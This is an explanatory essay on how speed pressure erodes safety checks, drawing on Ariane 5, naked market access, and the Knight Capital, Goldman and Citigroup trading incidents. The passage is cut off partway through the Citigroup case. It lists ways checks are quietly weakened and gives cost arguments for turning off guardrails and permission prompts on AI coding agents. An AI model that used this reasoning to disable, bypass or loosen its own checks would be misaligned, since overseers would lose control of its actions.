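# How performance pressure leads to quiet removal of safety checks in automated systems

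## What a pre-execution check costs and how it can be removed

Many automated systems run pre-execution checks, which test an action and let it go ahead only if it passes. A broker's computer compares an order with a credit limit, a factory press stays still until its guard is shut, and a coding assistant asks its user before it deletes a file. Checks take time and sometimes stop harmless actions, so people under pressure for speed or output always have a reason to remove them, and they often do so without telling anyone. The problem is older than AI, but it matters for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like run commands or change files. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, and each could have a check.

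### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about $370 million and a year's delay. The main account of the cause is *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996), the report of an independent panel that the European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency set up within days.

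The launcher steered by two inertial reference systems, units that work out its orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was in use and the other was on standby, and both ran the same software. Part of that software calculated a number called horizontal bias, which depends on the launcher's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit floating-point format, which can represent enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition began, the number exceeded the upper limit and the conversion failed, first in the standby unit and a fraction of a second later in the unit in use. The specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error, so both did. The unit in use then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as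 flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Checking the number's size before the conversion would have caught the problem. The engineers had analysed every operation that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They added protection to four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected.

The Inquiry Board was told that the engineers left three of the seven variables unprotected because of a maximum workload target of 80% for the unit's computer. Its report does not name the source of that testimony or explain the figure. Le Lann asked "Why 80%?" and suspected that the target was meant to guarantee that tasks would finish on time. Sommerville (2004), in teaching slides on the accident, gives dependability as the reason for wanting spare processor capacity. If that is right, the engineers gave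 up one safety measure partly to preserve another. It is clearer why they chose those three variables, which they reasoned were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

For horizontal bias, that reasoning was correct on Ariane 4, the older launcher for which engineers first developed the software, because its path in the first 40 seconds could not bring the number near the limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Ariane 5 also had no use for the calculation after lift-off. The calculation was part of a routine that aligns the inertial platform on the ground. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for 50 seconds so that a countdown halted at the last moment could restart without 45 minutes or more of realignment. Ariane 4 had needed this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept the routine so that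 both launchers would have common software.

Testing should have exposed the mismatch, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, so nobody tested the units against it. In 1992 the programme also dropped a plan to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight and used software models instead. The recorded reasons were that the units should already count as fully qualified and that the simulator's signals were not precise enough. The Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in the decision.

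The reviews failed because the source code did not refer directly to a justification for leaving three variables unprotected, and the volume of project documents hid the assumption from outside reviewers, "though not deliberately". Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, defend the omission, arguing that engineers who have proved that a condition cannot occur are entitled not to test for it, but they object to reusing a module whose code never stated the 16-bit limit. Le Lann doubts that the trade-off was necessary, because the main computer could have checked the incoming values without affecting the 80% target.

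The missing test was only part of the cause, because without the compulsory shutdown the units could have kept sending their best estimate of the launcher's orientation. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) accordingly recommends switching the alignment routine off after lift-off, no longer shutting the processor down on a fault, and running real trajectories through the units' electronics in tests.

### Delay, lost output and false alarms

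The Ariane engineers measured the burden of a check in processor load. In most systems, people first notice it as latency, the delay a check adds to each action. For AI agents, latency depends mainly on whether the check has to call a language model. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that tests an agent's actions against a written policy, and its fixed rules take less than a millisecond per step. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that looks up whether the files and modules named in a coding agent's command exist. It takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds, against 17.7 seconds for the strongest language-model judge in the comparison. Smaller models trained as guards fall in between. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 0.6 seconds per call, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports 1.57 seconds per step on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent's own work takes.

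If the agent has to wait for each verdict, these delays reduce throughput, the amount of work completed in a given time. In tests reported in *AgentBouncer* (2026), a supervisor that made about eight model-based decisions per coding task lengthened the average run from 60 to 108 seconds. Some of that time can be recovered without removing the check. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a verifier that checks whether an agent is following company policy. Using a smaller model in the verifier cut the median delay for an approved action from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds and brought throughput back to within 1.2% of the unchecked level. A good check can also save time. In Shan and colleagues' tests, checking cut total run time by 15.8% on 79 tasks because the agents no longer wasted steps recovering from commands that could not work. They had picked tasks where such errors occurred, so the average saving over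 all tasks would be smaller.

A check can also make mistakes, either by blocking or flagging a harmless action (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a miss). In the *Sapien* tests, every blocked action sent the agent back to propose another one, which took between 4.4 and 10.7 seconds depending on the model and the benchmark. A false alarm that interrupts a person is much more disruptive. False alarms can be common. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an experiment in which general-purpose monitors flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on an agent benchmark, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

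Two checks can add very different amounts of time to a long session. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, each an action such as reading a file or running a command. A guardrail, which is an automated check on what an AI system reads, writes or does, takes half a second. A permission prompt, which asks a person to approve an action before it runs, takes the person ten seconds to answer. For comparison with the agent's own working time, *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 5.3 seconds for a model call and 0.17 seconds for a tool call, based on 13 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant.

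| 200 tool calls | Time added | Total time | Sessions in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | none | about 18 minutes | 26 |
| Half-second guardrail | 1 minute 40 seconds | about 20 minutes | 24 |
| Ten-second approval | 33 minutes 20 seconds | about 52 minutes | 9 |

The guardrail adds about a tenth to the working time. The approvals nearly triple it and require a person to stay at the screen. The comparison is rough because some tool calls run for minutes, and the mean in the Copilot data is 16.7 seconds. At that mean, the session would last about 73 minutes without checks, and the approvals would lengthen it by a little under half.

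Sessions of two hundred tool calls are long, but they do happen. Liu and colleagues found a median of 13 calls per session, with one session in ten above 111. In the public coding sessions that SyFI TraceLab has collected from the agents Claude and Codex, the median is 23 and one session in a hundred exceeds 1,262. Ten-second approvals would add about two minutes to a session of 13 calls, which many people would put up with, but three and a half hours to a session of 1,262.

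### Six forms of removal

People rarely delete a check outright. They have at least six ways to weaken one:

- Disabling switches the check off for all actions, for a time or permanently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that skips all permission checks, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using it outside isolated environments.
- Sampling applies the check to only some actions, as when a payments firm screens one transfer in ten.
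- A bypass is a route by which an action avoids a check that remains in force for others, such as an "urgent" queue that skips the approval step.
- Moving the check after the action turns prevention into detection. A bank might send payments at once and screen them overnight.
- Loosening the threshold leaves the check running but makes it object less often. A trading desk might raise its maximum order from 10,000 shares to 10 million.
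- Failing open means that the action proceeds if the check itself breaks or times out. A shop's till might accept a card whenever the fraud filter does not answer in time.

The opposite arrangement is fail-closed, where a broken check stops the action. Which is safer depends on whether the system can stop safely. A factory press can, so an interlock, a device that prevents a machine or process from running unless a safety condition holds, normally keeps the machine still. A rocket cannot stop safely in flight. The Ariane units stopped on an error, as their specification required, and this destroyed the launcher. Shan and colleagues let an action pass when their check cannot determine whether a file or module exists. That is reasonable in their setting because a miss usually leads to an error message and a few wasted steps.

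The six forms differ in how easily an outsider can notice them. Disabling a check usually leaves a setting that an auditor can look up. A loosened threshold is harder to notice because the check still runs on every action and the logs show only passes. Similarly, if a software team marks a failing test as optional, its continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests every change before it is merged or released, still reports success. The unprotected Ariane variables come closest to sampling, since the same code checked four values but not the other three, and anyone who glanced at it would have seen protection.

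An override is a person's decision to allow an action that the check flagged. A single override doesn't weaken the check, but a person who approves everything has in effect disabled it, even though every prompt still appears on the screen. Erosion is the gradual loss of a check's coverage or force without a formal decision to abolish the check. Any mixture of these changes can cause erosion.

### When a check pays

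Some checks deserve to go. A check is worth its price when

p·r·L > c + f·d

Here p is the chance that an action would cause harm, r is the share of harm the check catches, and L is the loss when harm occurs, so the left side is the average loss the check prevents per action. On the right, c is the cost of running the check once, f is the false-alarm rate, and d is the cost of one false alarm.

If one command in 100,000 would destroy data that costs $100,000 to restore, the expected loss without a check is $1 per command. If waiting time is worth $72 an hour, or two cents a second, a half-second guardrail costs one cent per command. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless commands and each block delays work by ten seconds, false alarms add 0.2 cents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test in which an automatic classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous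 commands. At that rate, the guardrail is easily worth using, since it prevents 89 cents of expected loss per command for 1.2 cents.

A ten-second approval costs 20 cents. The human testers in the same experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so the approval prevents only 13.6 cents of loss, less than it costs even before counting false alarms. It would be worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeded about $147,000. The example shows why having a person review every command can be both the more expensive check and the less effective one, though Anthropic ran this test on its own product and catch rates will differ elsewhere.

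False alarms can also make the guardrail cost more than it saves. If each one takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, d rises from 20 cents to $12. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guardrail still saves comfortably more than it costs. At 8%, the false alarms alone cost 96 cents per command, more than the 89 cents of loss prevented, so on these numbers it would be right to switch the guardrail off.

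Whether the condition holds also depends on whose costs and losses are counted. The developer who waits pays c and d in full, while most of L may fall on the employer or on customers. A developer who expects to bear only 1% of the loss gains 0.89 cents of protection from the original guardrail, for 1.2 cents of waiting. It makes sense for that developer to turn the guardrail off, even though its protection is worth more than seventy times its cost when everyone's losses are counted.

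On Ariane 4, p for the horizontal bias conversion was practically zero, so no check would have been worth its overhead, however small. On Ariane 5, p was close to one. The software and workload target were the same, but nobody redid the calculation for the new trajectory. Two of the Inquiry Board's recommendations address this by asking the project to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values it will receive, and to give the documents that justify decisions about checks the same attention as the code.

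### Why removal stays quiet

Removing a check saves time the same day, but any resulting harm may take years to appear. A team that switches off the half-second guardrail for 10,000 actions, or fifty of the long sessions described above, saves 83 minutes of waiting and avoids about 100 false alarms. If each unchecked action carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of harm, the chance that all 10,000 pass without harm is (1 − 1/100,000) raised to the power 10,000, or about 90%, so the team will most likely notice no other effect.

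A run of harmless actions is very weak evidence that the check was unnecessary. Ten thousand in a row rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only a risk greater than about 1 in 3,300 per action. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 actions without an accident.

If a thousand teams turn off the guardrail in the same way, about 905 of them will have no accident, and they can truthfully tell the others that nothing happened. The remaining 95 or so will have about 100 accidents between them, each costing $100,000. Together, the thousand teams save about $120,000 in time and lose about $8.9 million that the guardrail would have prevented, but hardly any single team can see that total.

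Keeping the check does not correct the impression. Over 10,000 actions, the guardrail in the example raises about 100 false alarms and catches, on average, 0.09 dangerous commands, which is more than a thousand false alarms for each dangerous command caught. Someone who works beside it for a year may never see it stop anything that mattered, and will reasonably come to regard it as a nuisance. Theories of drift in organisations try to account for this kind of experience.

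All of this assumes that the risk stays the same from one action to the next. Ariane is a harder case because the risk was absent for years and appeared only with Ariane 5's new trajectory. The inertial units had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, and more Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed it.

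## Stock orders sent without risk checks to save time

In the late 2000s, some brokers in the US stock market let clients send orders to exchanges with no risk checks at all, a practice traders called "naked" access. Speed was one of the main attractions. The practice is an unusually clear case of much of an industry dropping a check to reduce delays, although the evidence for how widespread it was is weaker than the often-repeated figure of 38% suggests.

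### How an order reaches the exchange

Only members can trade directly on a US stock exchange, and members must be registered broker-dealers. A fund that wants to buy shares therefore sends its order to a broker, whose computer checks whether the client has enough credit, the price is close to the current market price, the size is plausible, and the client is allowed to trade that share. If the order passes, the computer sends it to the exchange with the broker's market participant identifier, a code that marks the broker as legally responsible for the trade.

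Clients who trade by computer can use faster routes to the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and exchanges, described these routes when it adopted its rule on the subject (SEC, 2010). With direct market access, the client's order still flows through the broker's systems. With sponsored access, it goes straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, sometimes with help from an outside technology company. Naked, or unfiltered, access is sponsored access in which nobody applies the broker's checks before the order arrives. It was a bypass because the same broker could still check its other clients' orders.

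Brokers who offered naked access were not clearly breaking a rule. The SEC's original proposal of January 2010 describes the earlier guidance from the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' self-regulatory body as mainly advisory. The exchanges let non-members trade through a sponsoring broker as long as the broker took responsibility for the trades and the parties signed certain contracts. The practice was no secret, but a broker with no checks between the client and the exchange might not know what the client was doing in its name.

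Supporters argued that other safeguards made up for the missing check. Sang Lee of Aite Group, a financial research firm, describes their case in *Land of Sponsored Access*, an article that followed the firm's December 2009 report on the subject. They said that brokers examined a client's systems before trading began, that clients usually ran sophisticated checks of their own, and that brokers received copies of trades afterwards. The first two safeguards depend on the client's software continuing to work and on the client leaving its limits alone. The third allows brokers to check trades only after they have happened. The SEC understood that some brokers simply accepted a client's assurance that controls were in place.

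### How much time the checks took

Lee puts the industry average for a typical set of pre-trade checks at about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second). The network connection took 450 microseconds on average and the exchange's gateway another 85, so the checks made up about a fifth of the total. A single check took five to ten microseconds, so 125 microseconds would cover about 12 to 25 checks run one after another.

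Lee also compares the total delay on each route:

| Route | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Traditional direct market access | 4,000 to 8,000 microseconds |
| Sponsored access with checks, from computers housed beside the exchange's | 550 to 750 microseconds |
| Naked access | 250 to 350 microseconds |

The two sets of figures are inconsistent. The network average alone is longer than the whole delay for naked access, so it probably includes clients with slower connections. The midpoints of the ranges for checked and naked sponsored access are also about 350 microseconds apart, much more than 125, which suggests that the extra equipment in the order's path added more delay than the checks themselves. The article does not explain how Aite Group collected the numbers, so they are best treated as rough estimates. They still show that a client already using sponsored access could roughly halve its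 delay by giving up the checks.

Skipping a 125-microsecond risk check matters because fast traders race each other. If a share's price rises on one exchange, an offer to sell at the old price may remain on another for a moment, and the first buyer to reach it takes the profit. A trader who arrives 125 microseconds later gets nothing. The check hardly affects throughput, because a program that sends 1,000 orders a second has 1,000 microseconds between orders, and the check finishes well within that time.

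Besides speed, the SEC lists as motives the secrecy of trading strategies, lower commissions and operating costs, and the discounts that exchanges give to members with high volumes, which several clients could reach together by trading under one identifier. Clients could also get most of these benefits from sponsored access with risk checks. Naked access added a shorter delay and a lower price, since Lee reports that brokers often charged more when they applied checks. Speed is therefore a well-documented motive for the market as a whole, but the public record contains little about why individual brokers and clients chose as they did.

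### How common naked access was

The usual estimate, from Aite Group, is that naked access accounted for 38% of average daily volume in the US stock market. The SEC took the figure from a December 2009 *Wall Street Journal* article that cited the firm's report, and used it in its analysis of the rule's benefits without describing how Aite Group had arrived at it.

Lime Brokerage gave a second estimate in a letter to the SEC, writing that naked access might account for between 10% and 38% of trading, and probably for a much greater share of orders placed. This is hardly independent confirmation, because the top of the range is the same 38% and Lee names Lime among the firms that campaigned against naked access. Even if the range is accurate, its upper end is nearly four times its lower end, so the true figure remains very uncertain.

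Estimates of sponsored access as a whole, which included naked access, raise further doubts because they differ widely. Aite Group reportedly put it at 50% of US volume, which would mean that about three-quarters of sponsored trading was naked. But a senior Nasdaq executive said in early 2009 that sponsored access could be "in excess of 15 percent" of that exchange's volume. The two figures could both be true if the practice was more common on other exchanges or grew quickly during the year.

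The estimates, including the 38% figure, also measure trading volume. The share of brokers offering naked access was probably much smaller, because a modest number of brokers serving very active clients could account for a large part of the market's volume. Industry contacts told SEC staff that very few small brokers, if any, offered it. The SEC believed that most of the 1,375 brokers its rule would cover already ran pre-trade checks of some kind. For its cost estimates, it assumed that 5% of the 1,375, or 69 firms, would have to build a system from scratch.

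### Two minutes of a runaway algorithm

To show what a missing check could allow, the SEC worked through an example. A trading program malfunctions and sends the same kind of order over and over, at 1,000 orders a second. Each order is for 300 shares at $20, or $6,000. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program enters

1,000 × 120 × $6,000 = $720 million

of orders. The speed comes from Lime, which had told the regulator that order rates could exceed 1,000 a second.

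A credit check would stop this almost at once. If the client's limit were $1 million, the program would reach it after 166 orders, in about a sixth of a second. Checking those orders at 125 microseconds each would take about 20 milliseconds of computing time. A person watching reports of completed trades could not react nearly as fast.

The $720 million is the value of the orders, not a loss. Many of the orders might never be filled, and the broker could resell shares it had bought by mistake. If every order were filled and the shares then sold for 5% less, the loss would be $36 million. That could still ruin a small broker, which would have to cover the loss if its client could not.

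The SEC also cited actual errors, though it did not attribute them specifically to naked access. One is directly relevant to the argument that monitoring after the trade is enough. In September 2009 Southwest Securities, a US brokerage, reported a $6.3 million quarterly loss because another broker trading through it had far exceeded its credit limits. According to the SEC, the exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest's controls did not let it respond in time, and the trading continued until the market closed.

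### Why cautious brokers might have given in

Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC argued that without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it anyway. Risk checks delayed orders, so a broker that kept them would lose clients who needed speed to brokers that skipped them. A rule requiring every broker to run checks would remove that disadvantage, because all clients would face the delay.

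Wedbush Securities, a brokerage, made a similar argument in its comments on the proposal, saying that filters on all orders would eliminate the speed difference and encourage firms to use them. Lee's report that checks made access more expensive is also consistent with the SEC's argument. That argument is a plausible forecast based on incentives, but the SEC named no broker that had given up its checks under this pressure.

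Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the aim of controlling risk, but many objected to the cost. A few concerned speed directly, including one that warned the added delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless and end their business. Fortis, a clearing bank, wrote that requiring risk systems independent of the client "could destroy the business model" for some arrangements. Others predicted that small firms would leave the market, and that with fewer firms offering to buy and sell, trading would become more expensive for everyone.

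Another objection was that the checks could raise false alarms. Traders using some strategies enter many orders and cancel most of them before they are filled. A check that treats every open order as if it will be filled can block such a client well before it nears its credit limit. Goldman Sachs suggested counting only completed trades. The SEC refused because a client can build up exposure within seconds. It did allow brokers to discount open orders based on how likely they were to be filled, provided they kept testing the model behind the discount.

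Estimates of the rule's cost depended on which firms were counted. The SEC estimated that it would cost the whole industry $114.4 million initially, or about $83,000 per broker, and nearly as much again each year. Commenters' estimates for a single firm ranged from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers needed only small upgrades. It estimated that a firm starting from nothing would spend about $270,000 to build the technology. The SEC accepted that the rule would add latency, could reduce trading volume and might hurt small brokers, but judged the protection worth it. It never estimated the dollar value of the losses the rule would prevent, so its figures don't show whether the checks would save more money than they cost.

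### What Rule 15c3-5 required

WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported that all five SEC commissioners voted on 3 November 2010 to ban naked access. SEC chair Mary Schapiro compared the practice to lending your car to an unlicensed friend and letting the friend drive alone.

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to any broker that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. It covers the broker's own trading as well as its clients'. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's automated checks must reject it if it would take the client or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders with implausible prices or sizes, apparent duplicates, and orders for securities that the client may not trade. The broker's surveillance staff must receive an immediate report of each trade.

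These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from an independent supplier and even run it on the supplier's premises, but only the broker may decide to change the settings. It may not rely on a system that the client designed or maintains, because the client would then be policing itself. The one exception is for a client that is also a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker can agree in writing to let such a client handle certain regulatory checks, such as whether an investment suits that customer. The broker that provides access always keeps control of the credit limits and the tests for mistaken orders, and it remains responsible for any checks it delegates.

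The broker must review at least once a year whether its controls work, following a written procedure and keeping a record. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. Several firms complained that this duplicated existing paperwork. The SEC wanted the most senior manager to be accountable for the controls, which makes it harder for a trading desk to weaken a check without anyone above it knowing.

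The rule bans naked access and any arrangement that replaces the advance check with a later one, and it no longer lets clients loosen the limits themselves. But it sets no numerical limits, so brokers must choose "appropriate" limits and "reasonably designed" controls. The SEC expected the test for duplicate orders to be more tolerant for a high-speed trader than for a private investor. A broker under pressure from an important client could therefore still raise a limit until the check rarely blocked an order. The annual review is the main protection against that.

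Brokers can also meet the rule with simpler checks that restrict how clients use their credit. In an example from the SEC, a client has a total limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges. The broker can set a separate limit of $200,000 at each, so that the check at one exchange doesn't need data on the client's orders at the others. However, the client cannot use the unused part of one limit on another exchange.

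### What happened to trading after the ban

The rule's main compliance date was 14 July 2011, but the SEC extended the deadline for the credit and capital checks to 30 November. The best evidence on their effects comes from *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021), which found that the checks slowed orders and drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market, but that trading became cheaper for those who remained.

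They compared trading in 120 US stocks, divided equally among large, medium and small companies, over the two months before and the two months after 30 November. For each stock on each day they estimated

outcome = the stock's usual level + time trend + β × (1 after the change, 0 before) + controls + error

so that β measures the shift at the change. For most trading costs, the controls were the share price, how much it moved that day and how heavily the stock traded. The full results are in their *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*.

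With the delay, traders accepted newly posted offers more slowly. The share of trades against these offers that came up to 200 microseconds after the offer appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that came more than 900 microseconds after rose by 2.5 points. The changes were larger for small and medium companies than for large ones. The number of quotes fell by about a quarter and the number of trades by about 15%, which fits the critics' prediction that some firms would withdraw.

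Costs fell because the slower pace protected market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. When prices change elsewhere, a market maker needs to withdraw its old offers before a faster trader takes them. Economists call the losses from failing to do so adverse selection, and market makers recover them by charging everyone a wider gap between buying and selling prices. After the change, the share of offers that market makers revised or cancelled within three milliseconds of a trade on another exchange rose by about 1.1 percentage points.

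Chakrabarty and colleagues measured adverse selection by price impact, or how far the market price moves in the direction of a trade in the seconds after it. Price impact one second after a trade averaged 0.028% of the share price, and it fell by 0.004 percentage points, or roughly a seventh. The effective spread, which measures what a trader pays relative to the middle of the market, averaged 0.067% and also fell by 0.004 percentage points. That was a drop of about 6%, or about a fifth of a cent per share. The part of the spread that market makers keep after adverse selection did not change measurably, so the saving went to the people trading with them.

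Other events could have produced the same pattern. Share prices moved less after 30 November, for example, and calm markets are usually cheaper to trade in. Several further tests make the ban a more likely explanation:

- Controlling for the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, gave similar results.
- The same comparison around 30 November 2012, when no new rule took effect, showed no significant fall in price impact. Combining the two years left a drop of 0.002 points after one second and 0.006 after 15 seconds that was specific to 2011, so the one-second effect was about half as large as in the main estimate.
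- Price impact did not fall around 14 July 2011, when the earlier parts of the rule came into force.
- In 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States, daily quotes rose slightly while quotes for the matching US stocks fell sharply. An estimate of spreads fell in both countries, but almost three times as far in the US.

This evidence doesn't identify which orders had been sent without risk checks, so the link to the ban still rests on timing and these comparisons. An earlier paper by four academics reported a larger benefit, a 9.6% fall in effective spreads, according to a broker's blog post, Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013). The smaller estimate from 2021 is safer to use.

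The objection that the ban would make trading more expensive therefore looks wrong for these stocks in these months. The checks did impose the delay critics feared, but part of what the fast traders lost had come at other traders' expense. The study does not measure how many mistaken orders the checks stopped, though stopping them was the checks' purpose. Adding checks to most other systems is unlikely to bring a similar benefit, because slowing a factory press or a coding agent does not usually lower anyone else's costs.

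### Making the checks faster

Firms still competed on speed after the ban. On the day the credit checks became compulsory, Flanagan (2011), in *Market Access Rule Debated*, quoted Adam Afshar, the head of an automated trading firm, who warned of a two-tier market in which brokers would trade faster than their customers. The rule also applies to brokers' own orders, but a broker can build the checks into its own trading system, while a client must send orders through someone else's. The American Bar Association's securities committee had expected some trading firms to register as brokers for this reason.

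Firms could also make the check faster, since the rule governs who controls it but doesn't regulate how long it takes. Comparing an order with a list of limits is simple arithmetic, which suits a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task. Ordinary software often runs its checks one after another, but an FPGA can run many at once while the order passes through the network equipment. Vendors now sell pre-trade checks built this way. Even if no single check became faster, running them all together would cut Lee's 125 microseconds to the time of the slowest one, about ten. Firms would then have much less reason to bypass the check, and no client would lose protection.

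The SEC issued further guidance on the rule in April 2014, in the form of answers to common questions. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no significant change in price impact around the guidance's release. By then, Knight Capital and Goldman Sachs had each sent the market large numbers of mistaken orders while the rule was in force.

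## Trading losses where controls were missing, lifted or overridden

Rule 15c3-5 required US brokers to check orders before they reached an exchange, but left the quality of the checks largely to them. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its order router had no effective check on what it sent out. At Goldman Sachs in 2013, an employee kept lifting a control that had worked. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Fast trading made all three accidents worse, but the regulators did not find that anyone had weakened a check to save time.

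### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main account of its accident is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The accident started in software that Knight had stopped using nine years before.

Knight's router, SMARS, split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another application, and did not retest Power Peg. Before the move, Power Peg would have stopped filling a 1,000-share order once ten child orders of 100 had traded,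 but afterwards it would have kept sending them.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. Knight began installing the code on eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. Nobody reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

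On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. That server turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had checks on mistaken orders, but most of them ran before orders reached its router, SMARS. The router had a price limit, but it did not cover orders received before the market opened, as these 212 were. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, even though another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete.

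Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made and could not stop new orders. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the people watching it had to know them already. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no automated control enforced. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and this started Power Peg on those servers as well.

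Knight also missed an early warning. From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

In its order, the SEC says that Knight's 2005 change disabled Power Peg's counter inadvertently. It gives no reason for the missing check on the router's output, and it does not say that Knight removed any check for speed. Knight may have left out the output check to avoid delays in a high-speed router, but it more likely overlooked the need for one. When Knight reviewed its controls in 2011 to prepare for the market access rule, staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later that year, another desk lost nearly $7.5 million by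 trading on leftover test data, and Knight fixed that problem without checking its other systems.

Deadline pressure may also have contributed, since the SEC had approved the exchange's programme only on 3 July, four weeks before it began. But the order does not link the missed server to haste, and the SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident.

### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

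As SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains, Goldman kept its own conditional offers to trade options inside a matching engine until a customer's order arrived to pair with them. A configuration error in new software turned these offers into live orders, all priced at $1. About 16,000 of them went to the options exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015).

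Two checks could have stopped most of the orders. One compared each order's price with the market price, but Goldman allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during normal hours. The SEC found that a range like the daytime one would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The other was a set of circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when their rate passed a certain level. The breakers tripped, but an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards.

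The SEC found that he believed he had the authority to do this, and that nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that he did not have authorisation from the options traders, and that nobody had told Mission Control about the switch to the new system the day before. The SEC also found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the breakers, and that the staff responsible did not fully understand them.

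This explains why the employee felt free to lift the breakers, but not what he hoped to achieve. He may have wanted to keep orders moving as the opening approached, or he may have thought the shutdowns were false alarms. The SEC's summary of its findings mentions neither motive, so it is only a guess that he did it for speed.

About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman could have lost $500 million, but the options exchanges cancelled or repriced many of its trades under their rules for "clearly erroneous" trades. This cut Goldman's loss to about $38 million, at the expense of the traders on the other side.

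Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A legal commentary in the National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015) objected that Goldman probably had reasonable procedures that a few employees failed to follow, and that regulators tend to judge controls with hindsight. This caution is fair, since a settlement gives only the regulator's side, but it is less convincing for the circuit breakers, because a policy can't do much if the people operating the control don't know the policy.

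### Citigroup in London, 2 May 2022

Two regulators investigated Citigroup's London broker. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe what happened to the order almost minute by minute.

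A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth about $444 billion.

The trader checked the size in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

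At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the override without reading the whole list. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

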